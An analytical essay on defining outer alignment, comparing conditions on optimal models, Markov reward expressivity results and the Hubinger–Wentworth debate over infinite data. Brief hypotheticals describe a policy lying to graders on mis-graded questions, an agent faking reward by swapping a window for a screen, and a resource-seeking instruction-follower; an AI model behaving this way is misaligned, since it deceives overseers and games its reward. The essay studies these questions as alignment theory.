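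The diagnosis also depends on the model class. *Inner Alignment*, an introductory post, compares two maze-solving models, one that looks for red doors using breadth-first search and one that looks for the exit using depth-first search. The programmer sees only which model performs better on the training mazes. Suppose the red-door model does, because it searches more efficiently. If the class contains only these two models, the exit model isn't optimal, so the objective doesn't meet the definition. If the engineers add an exit model that searches as efficiently as the red-door model, the objective meets it, although neither the reward nor the mazes have changed.

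### A reward of zero

Now suppose the designers give the agent 0 points whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, including the exit-seeker, so this reward satisfies the some-optimum condition. It also satisfies the condition for any other task, as long as the class contains at least one aligned model.

Nobody would train an agent this way, but the same problem affects more ordinary rewards. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the exit, and one of them crosses a flower bed that the designers want to keep. The exit reward counts as outer aligned under this definition because going round the flowers is optimal. If the trained agent tramples them, a designer who follows the commenter's diagnosis will blame the data. But adding more mazes with flower beds won't help, because both routes earn the same reward in all of them. The designer has to change the reward or find another way to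 break the tie.

Brown and colleagues ran into the zero reward while designing their driving test for robots. They define the *consistent reward set* of a policy π as all the rewards under which π is optimal:

CRS(π) = {R′ : π ∈ OPT(R′)}

The *aligned reward set* of a person's reward R contains the rewards that satisfy their containment condition from the previous section:

ARS(R) = {R′ : OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)}

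If "aligned" means optimal for the person, a reward meets the all-optima condition when it is in the aligned set. It meets the some-optimum condition when it is in the consistent set of at least one of the person's optimal policies. The zero reward is in every consistent set, but it is in the aligned set only if the person doesn't mind which policy the robot follows.

When rewards are weighted sums of features, two inequalities express the difference. Suppose the person has a single best action in each state. Compare that action with a worse one, and let d be the difference between the features the robot can expect to collect after each, if it then follows the person's policy. Write w′ for the robot's weights. For the robot's reward to be consistent with the person's policy, every such comparison must satisfy

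w′ · d ≥ 0

Alignment is guaranteed if w′ · d > 0 every time. Weights of zero satisfy the first inequality but not this one.

One of Brown and colleagues' test worlds is an island made of coloured squares. The person's reward weights are 50 for the green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square of water. Two questions are enough to test a robot there. The first is whether it prefers reaching the goal to visiting more white squares, and the second is whether it prefers white squares to blue ones. A robot with a reward of zero has no preference in either case, so it fails. A robot with weights of 50, −1 and −1 passes the first question but fails the second. If a dry route and a wet route to the goal are equally short, it may take either. The dry route is optimal for this robot, so its reward can be consistent with the person's policy even though that reward doesn't keep the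 robot out of the water.

### Removing information from an objective

The zero reward is the extreme case of a general rule. Suppose engineers replace an objective L with a less informative one, L′, and every model that was optimal stays optimal. Then

Opt(L) ⊆ Opt(L′)

If Opt(L) contains an aligned model, so does Opt(L′). Changing the objective from L to L′ can therefore turn a fail into a pass, but not the reverse. Under the all-optima condition, as long as L has a best model, the change can turn a pass into a fail but not a fail into a pass, because it can add misaligned models to the optimal set but can't remove any.

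Rounding is a simple example. If engineers replace each model's overall score with a coarser grade, the best models still get the top grade, and others may join them. An objective that passed at the start will still pass even if they keep merging grades until every model gets the same one.

Deleting training inputs has the same effect if the class contains all functions and the loss depends only on outputs. A model can then do as well as possible on each input separately, so removing one doesn't affect what is best on the others. In a smaller class, though, the old optima may not stay optimal. Suppose the class contains only GGG, which gives good answers on every input, and HHH, which gives harmful answers on every input. The loss counts errors against one label for each of a, b and c, and only the label on b is wrong. GGG makes one error and HHH makes two, so the objective passes. If the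 engineers delete the correct labels on a and c, GGG still makes one error but HHH makes none, so the objective fails.

In the original three-input example, the class has all eight models and the training data include only a and b. On the impact reading, only GGG is aligned, and the verdicts are:

| Objective | Best models | All-optima condition | Some-optimum condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | GGG, GGH | Fails | Passes |
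| Mislabelled | GHG, GHH | Fails | Fails |
| Constant | All eight | Fails | Passes |

The some-optimum condition distinguishes correct labels from wrong ones, which the all-optima condition could not do here. But engineers could make the mislabelled objective satisfy the condition either by correcting the label on b or by deleting both labels, and the condition does not rank one repair above the other.

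On the intent reading, even the mislabelled objective might satisfy this definition. A well-meaning model with a false belief about b could give the harmful answer there, like the assistant who buys you apples in the mistaken belief that you like them. If the model class contains such a model, that model can be optimal while still trying to help. For many bad objectives, one can imagine a well-meaning model whose mistakes earn the best score.

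Hubinger's definition of intent in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) may limit this, because it has us infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. An agent that always gives the harmful answer on b may appear to want the harm. Still, very few objectives would fail a test that requires only some optimal model to be aligned and defines "aligned" generously.

### Is it at least a necessary test?

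A defender can reply that the condition is a test an objective must pass before it is worth looking for better data. If an objective has optimal models and none of them is aligned, perfect optimisation is certain to produce a misaligned one. The commenter never offered the condition as a guarantee, and the comment has a separate category, inner failure, for objectives that pass and still produce misaligned models.

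This is a good reason to use the condition for screening, but the reason holds only if optimisation is perfect. Turner's objection to judging losses by their optimum therefore applies here too. The condition also rejects every objective that has no optimum, such as cross-entropy for a linear classifier on linearly separable data, even if all the labels are correct.

The comment can also be read as excluding the zero reward. It begins by describing an outer failure as a case where designers "mess up the objective", so that it wouldn't be the right one in deployment. A reward of zero is clearly the wrong objective for a maze. But if the definition excludes it only because it isn't "right", then applying the definition requires already knowing which objectives are right, which is what the definition was supposed to determine.

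A more useful clue is the commenter's description of a good objective as one that would produce the wanted behaviour if engineers optimised it in the deployment environment. A reward of zero fails this requirement because optimising it could produce any behaviour. Read this way, the comment requires every model that is optimal on deployment data to behave well, but only at least one of the models that are optimal on training data. The exit reward meets both requirements in the simple mazes, though not in the one with the flower bed. This proposal is better than the some-optimum condition alone, but it rejects the zero reward only because it requires every model that is optimal in deployment to behave well.

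The weaker condition also breaks an inference that Hubinger wanted outer alignment to support. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, outer alignment and *objective robustness* together imply intent alignment. Objective robustness means, roughly, that the goal a model's behaviour reveals fits the objective it was trained on. The inference holds if every optimal model is aligned, because a model that faithfully pursues the objective will then have aligned aims. It fails if only some optimal model is aligned, because an agent can faithfully pursue the exit reward and still trample the flowers, and any behaviour is faithful to a reward that is always zero.

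A commenter, apparently the same one, set out Hubinger's definition later in the thread after a discussion with Hubinger, and agreed that much of the confusion came from different uses of "inner alignment". They wrote that the earlier comment had used the term for something closer to *2D-robustness*. This covers two ways a trained model can fail in deployment even if the objective is right. It may be incompetent, or it may competently pursue a different goal. On Hubinger's account, outer alignment and 2D-robustness together give alignment. If designers had only the some-optimum condition in place of outer alignment, they would also need a reason to expect training to produce an aligned model rather than an equally optimal misaligned one.

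## Conditions between "all" and "some"

There are several options besides requiring every best-scoring model to be aligned and requiring only one. Some lie between the two, and some are even stricter than requiring all. Imagine a delivery robot with four routes to its destination. The coast road and the inland road are acceptable, while the short cuts through a garden and a playground are not. Here are five ways the designers could score the routes, where higher is better:

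| Coast road | Inland road | Garden | Playground | Strongest condition that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | The best routes are exactly the acceptable ones |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Every acceptable route beats every unacceptable one |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Some acceptable route beats every unacceptable one |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Some acceptable route is among the best |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | None of these |

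Each condition in the last column implies the ones below it. The all-optima condition holds in the first three rows, so a robot that always takes a best-scoring route is safe in all three. A robot that accepts any route with a score of at least 2 is safe in the first two rows, but in the third it may drive through the garden.

### One aligned model that beats every unaligned one

One way to think of outer alignment is as a problem of data quality. Suppose engineers use a general-purpose method such as reinforcement learning, which could produce an aligned policy if it had the right data. On this view, the objective is outer aligned if some aligned policy gets a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy. In terms of a loss:

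there is an M ∈ A with L(M) < L(M′) for every M′ ∉ A

This condition is equivalent to the all-optima condition whenever an optimal model exists. Like the some-optimum condition, it asks for only one aligned model, but that model must beat every unaligned model, not just tie with it. If an aligned model does this, no unaligned model can be optimal, so every optimal model is aligned. Conversely, if at least one optimal model exists and all optimal models are aligned, every unaligned model falls short of the optimum, so each optimal model beats all the unaligned ones.

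The two conditions differ when there is no best model. The one-weight classifier discussed earlier has the loss log(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows. The classifier counts as aligned if it favours the correct label, which it does when w > 0. At w = 1 its loss is 0.31, while every unaligned classifier has a loss of at least 0.69, so the objective passes. Swapping the labels gives the unaligned classifiers the lowest losses, so the objective fails. Both results are correct, and neither requires a penalty on large weights or a choice of training method.

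Even a small amount of bad data can make an objective fail. Suppose people grade answers to 1,000 questions, and on 10 of them they prefer a persuasive falsehood to the truth. An honest policy gets 990 points, while a policy that lies on only those 10 gets 1,000. Such errors are especially worrying because they reward deceiving the graders, and a more capable model may find more of them. Even if every grade were correct, a policy that lies only on questions outside the 1,000 would tie with the honest one.

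### Matching the aligned set exactly

If the best models were exactly the aligned ones, the objective would leave a model free to choose any acceptable behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies when a reward can do this. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. The designer names a set of acceptable deterministic policies. Under the *equal* criterion, all of these must have the best possible score and every other policy must have a lower one, so Opt = A. Under the *range* criterion, the acceptable policies may have different scores, as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable policy.

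Their main example has two states and two actions. For instance, the states could be two rooms that a robot cleans once each, and the actions could be sweeping and vacuuming. The neighbours tolerate vacuuming in one room but not in both. If 1 means sweeping and 2 means vacuuming, then π₁₂ is the policy of sweeping the first room and vacuuming the second. The policies π₁₁, π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable, and π₂₂ is not.

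A policy's score is the reward it earns in the first room plus the reward it earns in the second. Write V₁₂ for the score of π₁₂, and so on. Whatever the rewards are,

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁

because each side includes the reward for sweeping and the reward for vacuuming in both rooms. If the three acceptable policies all have the best score, m, this becomes m + V₂₂ = m + m, so V₂₂ is also m. Any Markov reward that makes all three acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable one optimal too.

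The range criterion is easy to meet here. If the robot gets one point for each room it sweeps, π₁₁ scores 2, π₁₂ and π₂₁ score 1, and π₂₂ scores 0.

Suppose the robot must vacuum exactly one room. Neither criterion can be met, because π₁₂ and π₂₁ would each have to score higher than both π₁₁ and π₂₂, but the two pairs always have the same total score. Abel and colleagues show that no change to the discount on later rewards, or to how actions lead from one state to another, makes such a task possible.

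*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a geometric test for whether one reward with a minimum score can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. Each policy is represented as a point according to how often it takes each action in each state. A suitable reward exists exactly when the smallest convex shape around the acceptable points doesn't meet the smallest convex shape around the unacceptable points. The four cleaning policies form a square. A straight line can separate π₂₂ from the other three, but if the robot must vacuum exactly one room, the acceptable policies are at opposite corners and the diagonals cross, so no single reward works. Two rewards, each with its own minimum, would work, with one ensuring that the robot vacuums at least one room and the other that it vacuums at most one.

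*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterises every set of policies that can be the optimal set of a Markov reward. Each such set is defined by a non-empty set o(s) of best actions for each state s, and contains exactly the policies that take only actions from o(s) in each state. The designer can produce any set of this form by giving a reward of 0 for actions in o(s) and −1 for all others. No other optimal set is possible, because an action in a given state has the same value under every optimal policy. Whether an action is among the best in one state therefore can't depend on which of the best actions the agent takes in another.

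In each of the cleaning robot's two rooms, either sweeping is best, vacuuming is best, or they tie, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible optimal sets of deterministic policies. The four policies form 15 non-empty sets, so 6 of those sets can't be the optimal set for any Markov reward. With three rooms, only 27 of the 255 non-empty sets can be the optimal set for some Markov reward.

A reward can therefore make one aligned policy the only optimal one even when no reward can make exactly the aligned policies optimal. If the agent reaches every state whatever it does, the designer can do this for any deterministic policy by making one action the best in each state. The reward for sweeping makes π₁₁, which sweeps both rooms, the only optimal policy. That policy bothers nobody, so the reward satisfies the all-optima condition. Requiring Opt = A would reject this reward only because it rules out other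 policies the neighbours would accept, so exact equality is a poor definition of outer alignment.

Sometimes it is impossible to make even one chosen policy the only optimal one. Abel and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches always have the same score. GGG and GGH tie in the three-input example for the same reason. Policies that have to be random are another problem. Skalse and Abate note that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if that mixture is optimal, then so is always playing rock.

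A reward that depends on the past can meet the equal criterion in more cases. If the robot loses a point for vacuuming a second room, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and −1, which meets the criterion. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because they doubt an agent could feasibly learn from such rewards.

The same obstacle arises outside reinforcement learning. A loss that averages over inputs is also a sum of separate terms, so if the model class contains all functions, an optimal model can combine the best answers to different inputs in any way. Such a loss can't encode a rule that allows one rude answer but not two.

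Equality is easy to achieve when each action is acceptable or unacceptable on its own. Banihashem and colleagues mostly specify admissible policies this way, by listing the permitted actions for each state, and they ignore what a policy would do in states it never visits. Skalse and Abate's reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for others then makes exactly the admissible policies optimal. So the problem that Banihashem and colleagues study must be NP-hard because of their other aims, staying close to an existing reward and performing well under it.

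Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies only with policies that differ from one of them in a single state, because a reward that makes the acceptable policies better than these also makes them better than all the rest. They ran it on 200 randomly chosen sets of policies per setting, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The range criterion could be met more often than the equal one, and sets of very different policies were the hardest to express.

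In another experiment, an agent moved around a small grid containing a goal and a fire, with a 35% chance of slipping sideways at each step. Only two policies were acceptable, both extremely cautious near the fire. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, made other policies optimal. With a reward from the algorithm, a standard learning method quickly found one of the two acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

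### Counting only models that pursue the objective

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks whether we would like a model that was trying to optimise for the given loss or reward. Hubinger's 2021 definition, which Turner quotes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, similarly requires that "a model that optimizes for that loss/reward function" would be desirable. Applied to optimal models, the condition becomes:

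every model in Opt(L) that pursues L is in A

An optimal model with an aim other than the objective no longer counts against the objective. In the mazes with red exits, for example, the model that seeks red isn't pursuing the exit reward, so the exit reward meets the condition even if optimality is judged only on the training mazes.

Hubinger's overview isn't consistent about this. In discussing a proposal to train agents in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and perhaps following human instructions, Hubinger writes that outer alignment depends on how the models that perform optimally in training behave in deployment. One worry is an agent that follows instructions only because it expects this to help it acquire resources. If such an agent performs optimally in training, it counts against the objective by the standard in this passage, but not by the overview's opening definition,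 because the agent is pursuing resources rather than the reward.

The meaning of "pursuing a reward" is also unclear. It could mean caring about the number that the reward process produces. Turner argues that no objective would then be outer aligned, because a capable enough agent could always get a higher number by altering the process. Penalties for tampering wouldn't prevent this if the agent cares about its long-run average reward, since they would apply only during the few steps before the alteration. In comments on a draft of Turner's essay, Christiano clarified that the reward needn't capture human preferences exactly. For example, it would be enough for the two to correlate so well in the situations the agent can reach that the agent can't predict where they differ.

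Hubinger later gave Turner a definition that avoids the tampering problem. Under this definition, the model should have the goal that the reward describes, so if the reward is for collecting gold coins, the model should care about gold coins. Turner tested this with an imaginary trainer who watches an agent through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever the agent appears to reach a gold coin. The agent could cheat by replacing the window with a screen that shows it touching gold while it really touches silver. This doesn't make the reward misaligned under Hubinger's definition, because an agent that wants gold coins has no reason to cheat. It also doesn't matter that an agent that touched any metal disc would have earned the same reward in training. Turner wrote this up as a dialogue, which Hubinger accepted as a reasonable representation. The Hubinger character adds that, in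 practice, engineers would probably need more reward data to rule out silver coins.

Turner calls this definition "pretty lax". Another drawback is that it applies to an objective together with an interpretation of it, and the scores alone don't determine which interpretation is right. For example, if every disc in training is a gold coin, a reward for gold coins and a reward for metal discs give identical scores, but one can meet the definition while the other doesn't, because the designers describe them differently.

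Hubinger has also criticised the framework itself. In a passage that Turner quotes, Hubinger says its biggest mistake was the assumption that the right way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned loss and then a model that optimises for it.

### Judging the model that training selects

Another option is to let the training method select among the optimal models. If T(L) is the model that a particular method produces when it optimises L perfectly, the condition is T(L) ∈ A. This is weaker than the all-optima condition because it places no requirement on optimal models that training doesn't produce. It is stronger than the some-optimum condition, which only requires that an aligned optimal model exists, not that training produces it.

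In the three-input example, the correct objective passes if the method produces GGG, and the mislabelled objective fails with every method. Gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged under the constant objective, so that objective passes only if the model was aligned before training.

If there is at least one optimal model, the conditions have this order, from strongest to weakest:

Opt(L) = A ⇒ every aligned model beats every unaligned one ⇒ all-optima condition ⇒ T(L) ∈ A ⇒ some-optimum condition

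(The second step also needs at least one aligned model to exist.)

The condition on models that pursue the objective doesn't fit into this ordering. The all-optima condition implies it, but it implies the some-optimum condition only if at least one optimal model pursues the objective. Neither it nor T(L) ∈ A implies the other. In the mazes with red exits, the exit-seeker is aligned, so the condition on pursuers holds, but training may produce the red-seeker. The condition fails if one of two equally short routes crosses a flower bed, because an agent that pursues the exit reward may trample the flowers, yet training may still produce an agent that goes round them.

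Turner goes further and doesn't require the trained model to be optimal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake, but rewarding them helps produce the desired behaviour. Similarly, rewarding an AI whenever it makes its trainer smile looks hopeless when judged by its optimum, but Turner argues that nobody yet knows what values this training would produce. If we judge an objective only by the trained model, it can pass even when all its optimal models are misaligned and it therefore fails the some-optimum condition.

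The drawback of this condition is that someone has to predict what training will produce. Turner expects useful progress on such predictions but doubts there will be time to develop a precise theory before it matters. Until there is one, it will often be impossible to tell in advance whether an objective meets the condition.

### Ties in other fields

Economists, optimisation researchers and learning theorists have faced similar choices in problems with multiple solutions. These problems are analogous to outer alignment, not special cases of it, but they show the benefits of each choice.

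In *mechanism design*, economists write the rules of an auction, a vote or another game so that self-interested players bring about a desired outcome. A game can have several *equilibria*, combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Weak* (or partial) implementation requires at least one equilibrium to have a desired outcome. *Full* implementation requires the equilibrium outcomes to be exactly the desired ones.

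Suppose two witnesses both saw the colour of a traffic light, and each receives $10 if their reports match. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, but so is both telling the same lie, so the scheme implements honesty weakly but not fully. Requiring only weak implementation makes the economist's search much easier because, by the revelation principle, it is enough to consider games in which players report what they know and honesty is an equilibrium. Full implementation is harder to achieve, but it protects against players settling on a bad equilibrium.

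*Bilevel optimisation* covers problems where a leader moves first and a follower then does whatever is best for itself. For example, a city sets a bridge toll, knowing that drivers will take a free road if the toll is above $5. At exactly $5, drivers are indifferent. In the *optimistic* version, they then take the bridge, so the best toll is $5. In the *pessimistic* version, they take the free road, so the city should charge slightly less than $5. But then there is no best toll, because the city could always charge a little more and still stay below $5. Optimistic problems are more likely to have a solution and are often easier to solve, while a pessimistic solution is safe however the follower breaks ties. The reward design of Banihashem and colleagues is pessimistic, which is why it needs a margin.

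Learning theorists study *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which means choosing, from a given class of rules, one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. In the standard theory of yes-or-no classification, if any method can learn a class reliably, then every ERM method can, so theorists can ignore how a method chooses among rules that tie for the fewest errors. Amit Daniely and colleagues showed in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM Principle* that when the number of possible labels is unlimited, some ERM methods can fail on a class that another method learns reliably.

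Their argument works roughly as follows. A library has a million books and a secret list that may include some of them. Every book on the list has a label that reproduces the whole list, and every other book has a blank label. A learner looks at 1,000 random books and finds only blank labels. One rule that fits this sample perfectly is that every label is blank. Another is that the list contains every book the learner hasn't seen. If the list is empty, the second rule is wrong for about 99.9% of the books. The first rule is much safer, because if even 1% of the books were on the list, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.004%, and seeing just one would reveal the whole list.

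Both learners minimise the training error, but only one learns reliably. The other fails in a large enough library, however many books it samples. If theorists required every ERM method to succeed, they would have to call this problem unlearnable, although it has an easy solution. If they require only that some method succeed, the problem counts as learnable, but they then have to specify how the learner should break ties.

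## Taking the optimum over unlimited data

Hubinger published a new definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* on 9 November 2020, while the argument under Wentworth's post was still continuing. An objective is outer aligned under this definition if all the models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. A reader asked which distribution the infinite data came from, and Hubinger added a footnote saying that the model must have "optimal loss on all data points that it ever encounters". In reinforcement learning, the model must follow an optimal policy for the actual *Markov decision process* (MDP) that it experiences. An MDP is the usual mathematical description of an environment, consisting of its states, the available actions, the chances of moving between states, and the rewards.

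This definition still covers all optimal models, but Hubinger added unlimited data to keep generalisation out of it. A model that already gives the best response to every input has no unfamiliar inputs to generalise to, so the inductive biases of training stop mattering. Hubinger also concluded that deception is never an outer alignment failure, because a deceptive model must misbehave on some data point.

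This definition changes how birth control is classified. In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Wentworth classed it as an outer failure because the ancestral environment had no pills. Unlimited data would include the modern world, where people who want the pill tend to have fewer children. Wanting it would then no longer be optimal for fitness, so the failure would lie in how the trained "model" generalised rather than in the objective.

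An objective of maximising paperclips is still not outer aligned with unlimited data, since more data only makes the optimal model better at producing paperclips. A commenter on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* thought of outer alignment as getting an AI to know what we want and inner alignment as getting it to care, and had the impression that a powerful enough AI would be outer aligned by default. Under Hubinger's definition it wouldn't be, because a paperclip maximiser may understand people perfectly and still use that understanding to get more steel for paperclips.

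### A circular definition and its repair

In an early version of Hubinger's post, an agent was intent aligned if the objective revealed by its behaviour was "aligned with humans". One reader asked whether an objective is aligned if the particular agent pursuing it can do no harm, or only if no agent could do harm by pursuing it, however powerful. For example, a weak robot that wants to beat you at chess just plays good moves, but a stronger one with the same goal might drug your tea.

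Hubinger's first answer was to reuse outer alignment, so that an agent was intent aligned if its behavioural objective was outer aligned. But outer alignment already referred to intent alignment, and a commenter pointed out that each term now depended on the other. Hubinger left outer alignment alone and changed intent alignment to refer to optimal policies. Write B(M) for the objective that model M's behaviour reveals. The full definition is then:

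r is outer aligned if, for every M ∈ Opt∞(r), the optimal policy for B(M) is impact aligned

This definition rests on people's judgement of actions, so it is no longer circular. It also settles the chess question. If drugging your tea raises the chance of winning, the optimal policy for winning includes it, so even the weak robot is not intent aligned.

But the repair brings back the choice between "all" and "some", because "the optimal policy" assumes that B(M) has only one, and it may have several. If an agent's behaviour reveals that it wants to reach the exit by the shortest route, and one of two equally short routes crosses the flower bed, the definition still has to specify whether both routes must be acceptable or only one. Requiring both fits Hubinger's aims better, since the definition is meant to support a guarantee.

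### Four kinds of unlimited data

A reviewer of Hubinger's post found the definitions confusing and wanted mathematical notation and a very simple toy model. The three-input example can serve as one, but "infinite data" has at least four possible meanings:

- Endless draws from the training distribution. Engineers go on sampling from the same source forever.
- Every possible input. The model must be optimal on each one, however unlikely.
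- Every input the model ever meets, in training or in use. This is the wording of Hubinger's footnote.
- The deployment distribution. Each input counts as often as it occurs in use.

Participants in the thread switched between these interpretations of unlimited data. Hubinger said that infinite data included all the training data and all the deployment data, but that for reinforcement learning one could use the deployment MDP. The commenter who had set out Hubinger's position described infinite data as every possible input appearing in training. Wentworth suggested that Hubinger really wanted the deployment distribution.

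To apply the last three meanings, we need to know how the objectives would score answers to c, the input that never occurs in training. Suppose a harmful answer on c would cost one point under both the correct and the mislabelled objective, and the constant objective would still give every model 0. Suppose also that the model meets all three inputs in use. On the impact reading, with the best models in brackets, the verdicts are:

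| Data | Correct | Mislabelled | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless training draws | Fails (GGG, GGH) | Fails (GHG, GHH) | Fails (all eight) |
| Every possible input | Passes (GGG) | Fails (GHG) | Fails (all eight) |
| Every input the model meets | Passes (GGG) | Fails (GHG) | Fails (all eight) |
| Deployment distribution | Passes (GGG) | Fails (GHG) | Fails (all eight) |

In every row except the top one, the definition accepts correct labels and rejects wrong labels and the absence of labels. Neither earlier condition did this on the training inputs.

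The constant objective fails throughout because unlimited data removes only the ties that come from missing data. If the objective gives a good answer and a harmful one the same score, more data on that input won't break the tie.

### Infinite data from the wrong distribution

The commenter who explained Hubinger's position wrote that infinite data leaves nothing to generalise. Wentworth replied that this was "just wrong". Generalisation error comes from a difference between the process that produced the data and the environment where people use the model, and no amount of data removes that difference.

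The formula for expected loss makes the point directly. With a finite list of inputs, and p(x) for the probability of input x,

L(M) = Σ p(x) ℓ(M, x)

If p(c) = 0, the term for c is zero whatever the model does on c, so L(M) doesn't depend on the model's behavior there. Collecting more data only makes the measured average a better estimate of L(M). The chance that n independent draws all miss an input of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to about 0.005% after 10,000 draws when p is one in a thousand, but stays at 100% for any n when p is zero.

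With continuous inputs, this freedom exists even inside the region that training covers. Suppose each input is a real number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability of drawing exactly 0.5 is zero, so a model can do anything at 0.5 and still have the best expected loss. Digital inputs are finite in number, but there are about 10^72,247 possible colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels per colour. A camera pointed at fields will produce most of these with zero or near-zero probability.

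Even a very rare training input can change which models are exactly optimal. If c had a probability of one in a trillion in training, GGH would score a trillionth of a point less than GGG and would no longer be optimal. Wentworth worried that a model could get a high reward in training and still misbehave on an input that is rare in training but common in use. Hubinger answered that a high reward isn't enough, because the definition requires perfect performance, including on the rare input.

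### How much of each kind of data?

If infinite data includes both training and deployment data, the definition also needs to specify the proportion of each. Wentworth pointed out that the training distribution could supply 25% of the data or 98%, and that the optimal strategy could differ between the two. Both kinds of data could even be infinite while the share from deployment approaches zero. For instance, the number of deployment data points could grow as the square root of the total, with 1,000 in the first million and 10,000 in the first hundred million. The optimum in the limit would then be whatever is optimal on the training distribution.

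Hubinger replied that this matters only in reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, where every input has a label, perfect loss requires being correct on every data point, so it makes no difference how often each one appears.

That is right if every input always has the same label and the model class is rich enough to fit them all, but Wentworth denied that real data are like this. For example, a system might predict from MRI scans whether patients have cancer. In a finite data set, the same image will probably never occur twice, so a model can label every image correctly by memorising the labels. With infinite data, images would repeat, and their labels would sometimes disagree because a scan doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer. The model would then have to predict the more common label.

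Suppose that 30% of the patients with a certain image have cancer in the training hospital, and 60% in the hospital that will use the system. If the image is equally common in both, and deployment supplies a share s of the data, the proportion with cancer in the combined data is

0.3(1 − s) + 0.6s = 0.3 + 0.3s

A model that makes as few errors as possible should answer "cancer" once the probability of cancer exceeds one half, which happens when s is more than two thirds. With Wentworth's 98% of training data, the best answer is "no cancer", and with 25% it is "cancer". If the cancer rate for this image were the same in both hospitals, the mix of data from the two hospitals wouldn't matter to a model that can treat each image separately.

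Wentworth extended the argument from identical images to images that the learner treats alike. Consider a driving network that is too small to tell an icy road from a wet one, so it must drive either slowly on both or at normal speed on both. Driving slowly costs 1 point on a wet road because the car arrives late, and nothing on ice. Driving at normal speed costs nothing on a wet road and 3 points on ice, because the car skids. If a share p of the roads are icy, the average losses are

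slow: 1 − p
normal: 3p

so slow driving is better when p is more than a quarter. Say that training has no icy roads and 60% of the roads in use are icy. With 98% training data, p is 0.012 and the skidding model is optimal. With 25% training data, p is 0.45 and the slow one is. Whether this loss counts as outer aligned therefore depends on a percentage that Hubinger's definition leaves open.

The exchange ended in a disagreement about what definitions are for. Wentworth said that assuming the true label is always a fixed function of the input, and that the learner can represent that function, removes everything that makes generalisation hard in practice. Hubinger agreed and said that was the point. Wentworth wanted a definition that separates generalisation problems from other problems when they occur, instead of one that works only when generalisation problems can't occur.

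Wentworth's argument is stronger, but the thread already contained a remedy. Evaluating the optimum only on the deployment distribution determines the mix of data. In the examples, the best scan reader then answers "cancer" and the best driver goes slowly. If training produces something else because the training data were different, we can call that a generalisation error. The drawback is that we can then judge an objective only for a particular use. A loss might be outer aligned for one hospital but not for another, and the designers have to predict where people will use the model and how those places will change.

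### Losses with a unique best prediction

Noisy labels do less damage if the model gives probabilities instead of answers. A *scoring rule* is a loss for probability forecasts. It is *proper* if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse.

Cross-entropy is strictly proper. If the true chance of cancer is p and the model says q, the expected loss is

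−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

When the true probability of cancer, p, is 0.3, the expected log loss is 0.611 for a forecast q of 0.3, 0.639 for 0.2 and 0.693 for 0.5. In general, the expected log loss is a fixed amount due to the noise plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which is zero only when they are equal. If the loss instead counts errors, forecasts of 1% and 30% tie because both lead to the answer "no cancer".

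If the model class contains the true probabilities, all optimal models under a strictly proper scoring rule make the same predictions on every input with positive probability. On those inputs, either every optimal model behaves acceptably or none does, so the choice between "all" and "some" doesn't matter. But a model that matches the true probabilities may still behave unacceptably. If 1% of the replies to some question in the training data are attempts at fraud, every optimal model gives fraudulent replies to that question a total probability of 1%.

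This agreement has limits. A restricted class can produce ties again. For example, if the true probability is 50% and the class offers only 40% and 60%, both are optimal. Optimal models can also still differ on inputs of probability zero. Finally, the argument concerns only predictions, and two models could make the same predictions for different reasons, so "all" and "some" may still differ on the intent reading.

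Language models learn mostly from losses of this kind. An essay published by Conjecture, an AI safety company, describes the outer objective of such training as Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the training distribution, which means giving each continuation the probability it has in that distribution, given the text so far. That probability is a ratio:

P(next word | prompt) = P(prompt followed by next word) / P(prompt)

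If a prompt has probability zero under the training distribution, the conditional probability of any continuation is zero divided by zero. The distribution therefore doesn't determine a best prediction for that prompt, and no amount of extra text from the same distribution would change that. One way to fill the gap is to use a universal prior, which gives every computable text a nonzero probability.

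### Memorising a finite list

Hubinger's footnote covers only the data points a model actually encounters. Ngo objected that any model encounters finitely many, so it could be optimal just by memorising the answers, and suggested that Hubinger must have meant all the data points the model *could* encounter. Hubinger replied that this would be a stronger requirement than necessary, and harder to define because it depends on what might have happened. It was enough, Hubinger said, for the model to give the optimal answer to every input it actually receives.

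Another commenter thought this missed Ngo's point. A memorised list of the right answers always achieves perfect loss, so it is among the optimal models for every objective, but it doesn't seem intent aligned. If memorisation never counts as intent aligned, no objective can be outer aligned.

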